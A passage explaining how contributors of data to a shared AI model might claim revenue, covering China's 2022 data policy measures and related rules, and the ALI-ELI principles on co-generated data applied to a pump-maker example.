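China's leadership has endorsed payment by contribution more openly. In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued 20 policy measures on data. The measures state that those who invest and contribute should benefit, and that the market should assess each contribution and set the reward. They mention dividends and commissions as ways to share revenue. They also separate the rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to sell products made from them, so a company could keep its records and still license their use for a shared model.

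This is a policy, not a contract law that a company could use to claim a percentage. It doesn't prescribe a formula, test set or performance measure, so the pump makers would still have to choose all three.

Since January 2024, accounting rules have set out when Chinese companies can record data as assets on their balance sheets. China's revised law against unfair competition, in force since October 2025, prohibits companies from using theft, fraud or similar means to take data that another company lawfully holds. These rules may help a company show what it spent on its data and defend that data against copying, but neither sets the company's share of a joint model's revenue.

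### The ALI-ELI principles

The American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, two associations of legal experts, published *Principles for a Data Economy* in 2021 as non-binding guidance for courts, lawmakers and contract drafters. Part of the text deals with co-generated data, which several parties helped to produce. For example, a pump's readings are co-generated when the manufacturer built the sensors and a waterworks ran the machine.

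Under the principles, a party that helped to generate data may have a right to access them, but normally has no right to a share of the profits that someone else makes from them unless a contract provides for one. An exception applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The party's contribution was too distinctive to replace, or cost it significant effort or money.
- The profits are exceptionally high.
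- The party was in no position to bargain effectively for payment when it contributed.

A waterworks would probably fail the first condition, because many others could have supplied similar readings. C might meet that condition if its breakdown records were expensive to collect. But C negotiated with A and B before training began, so it would probably fail the last condition and receive whatever share the contract gives it.
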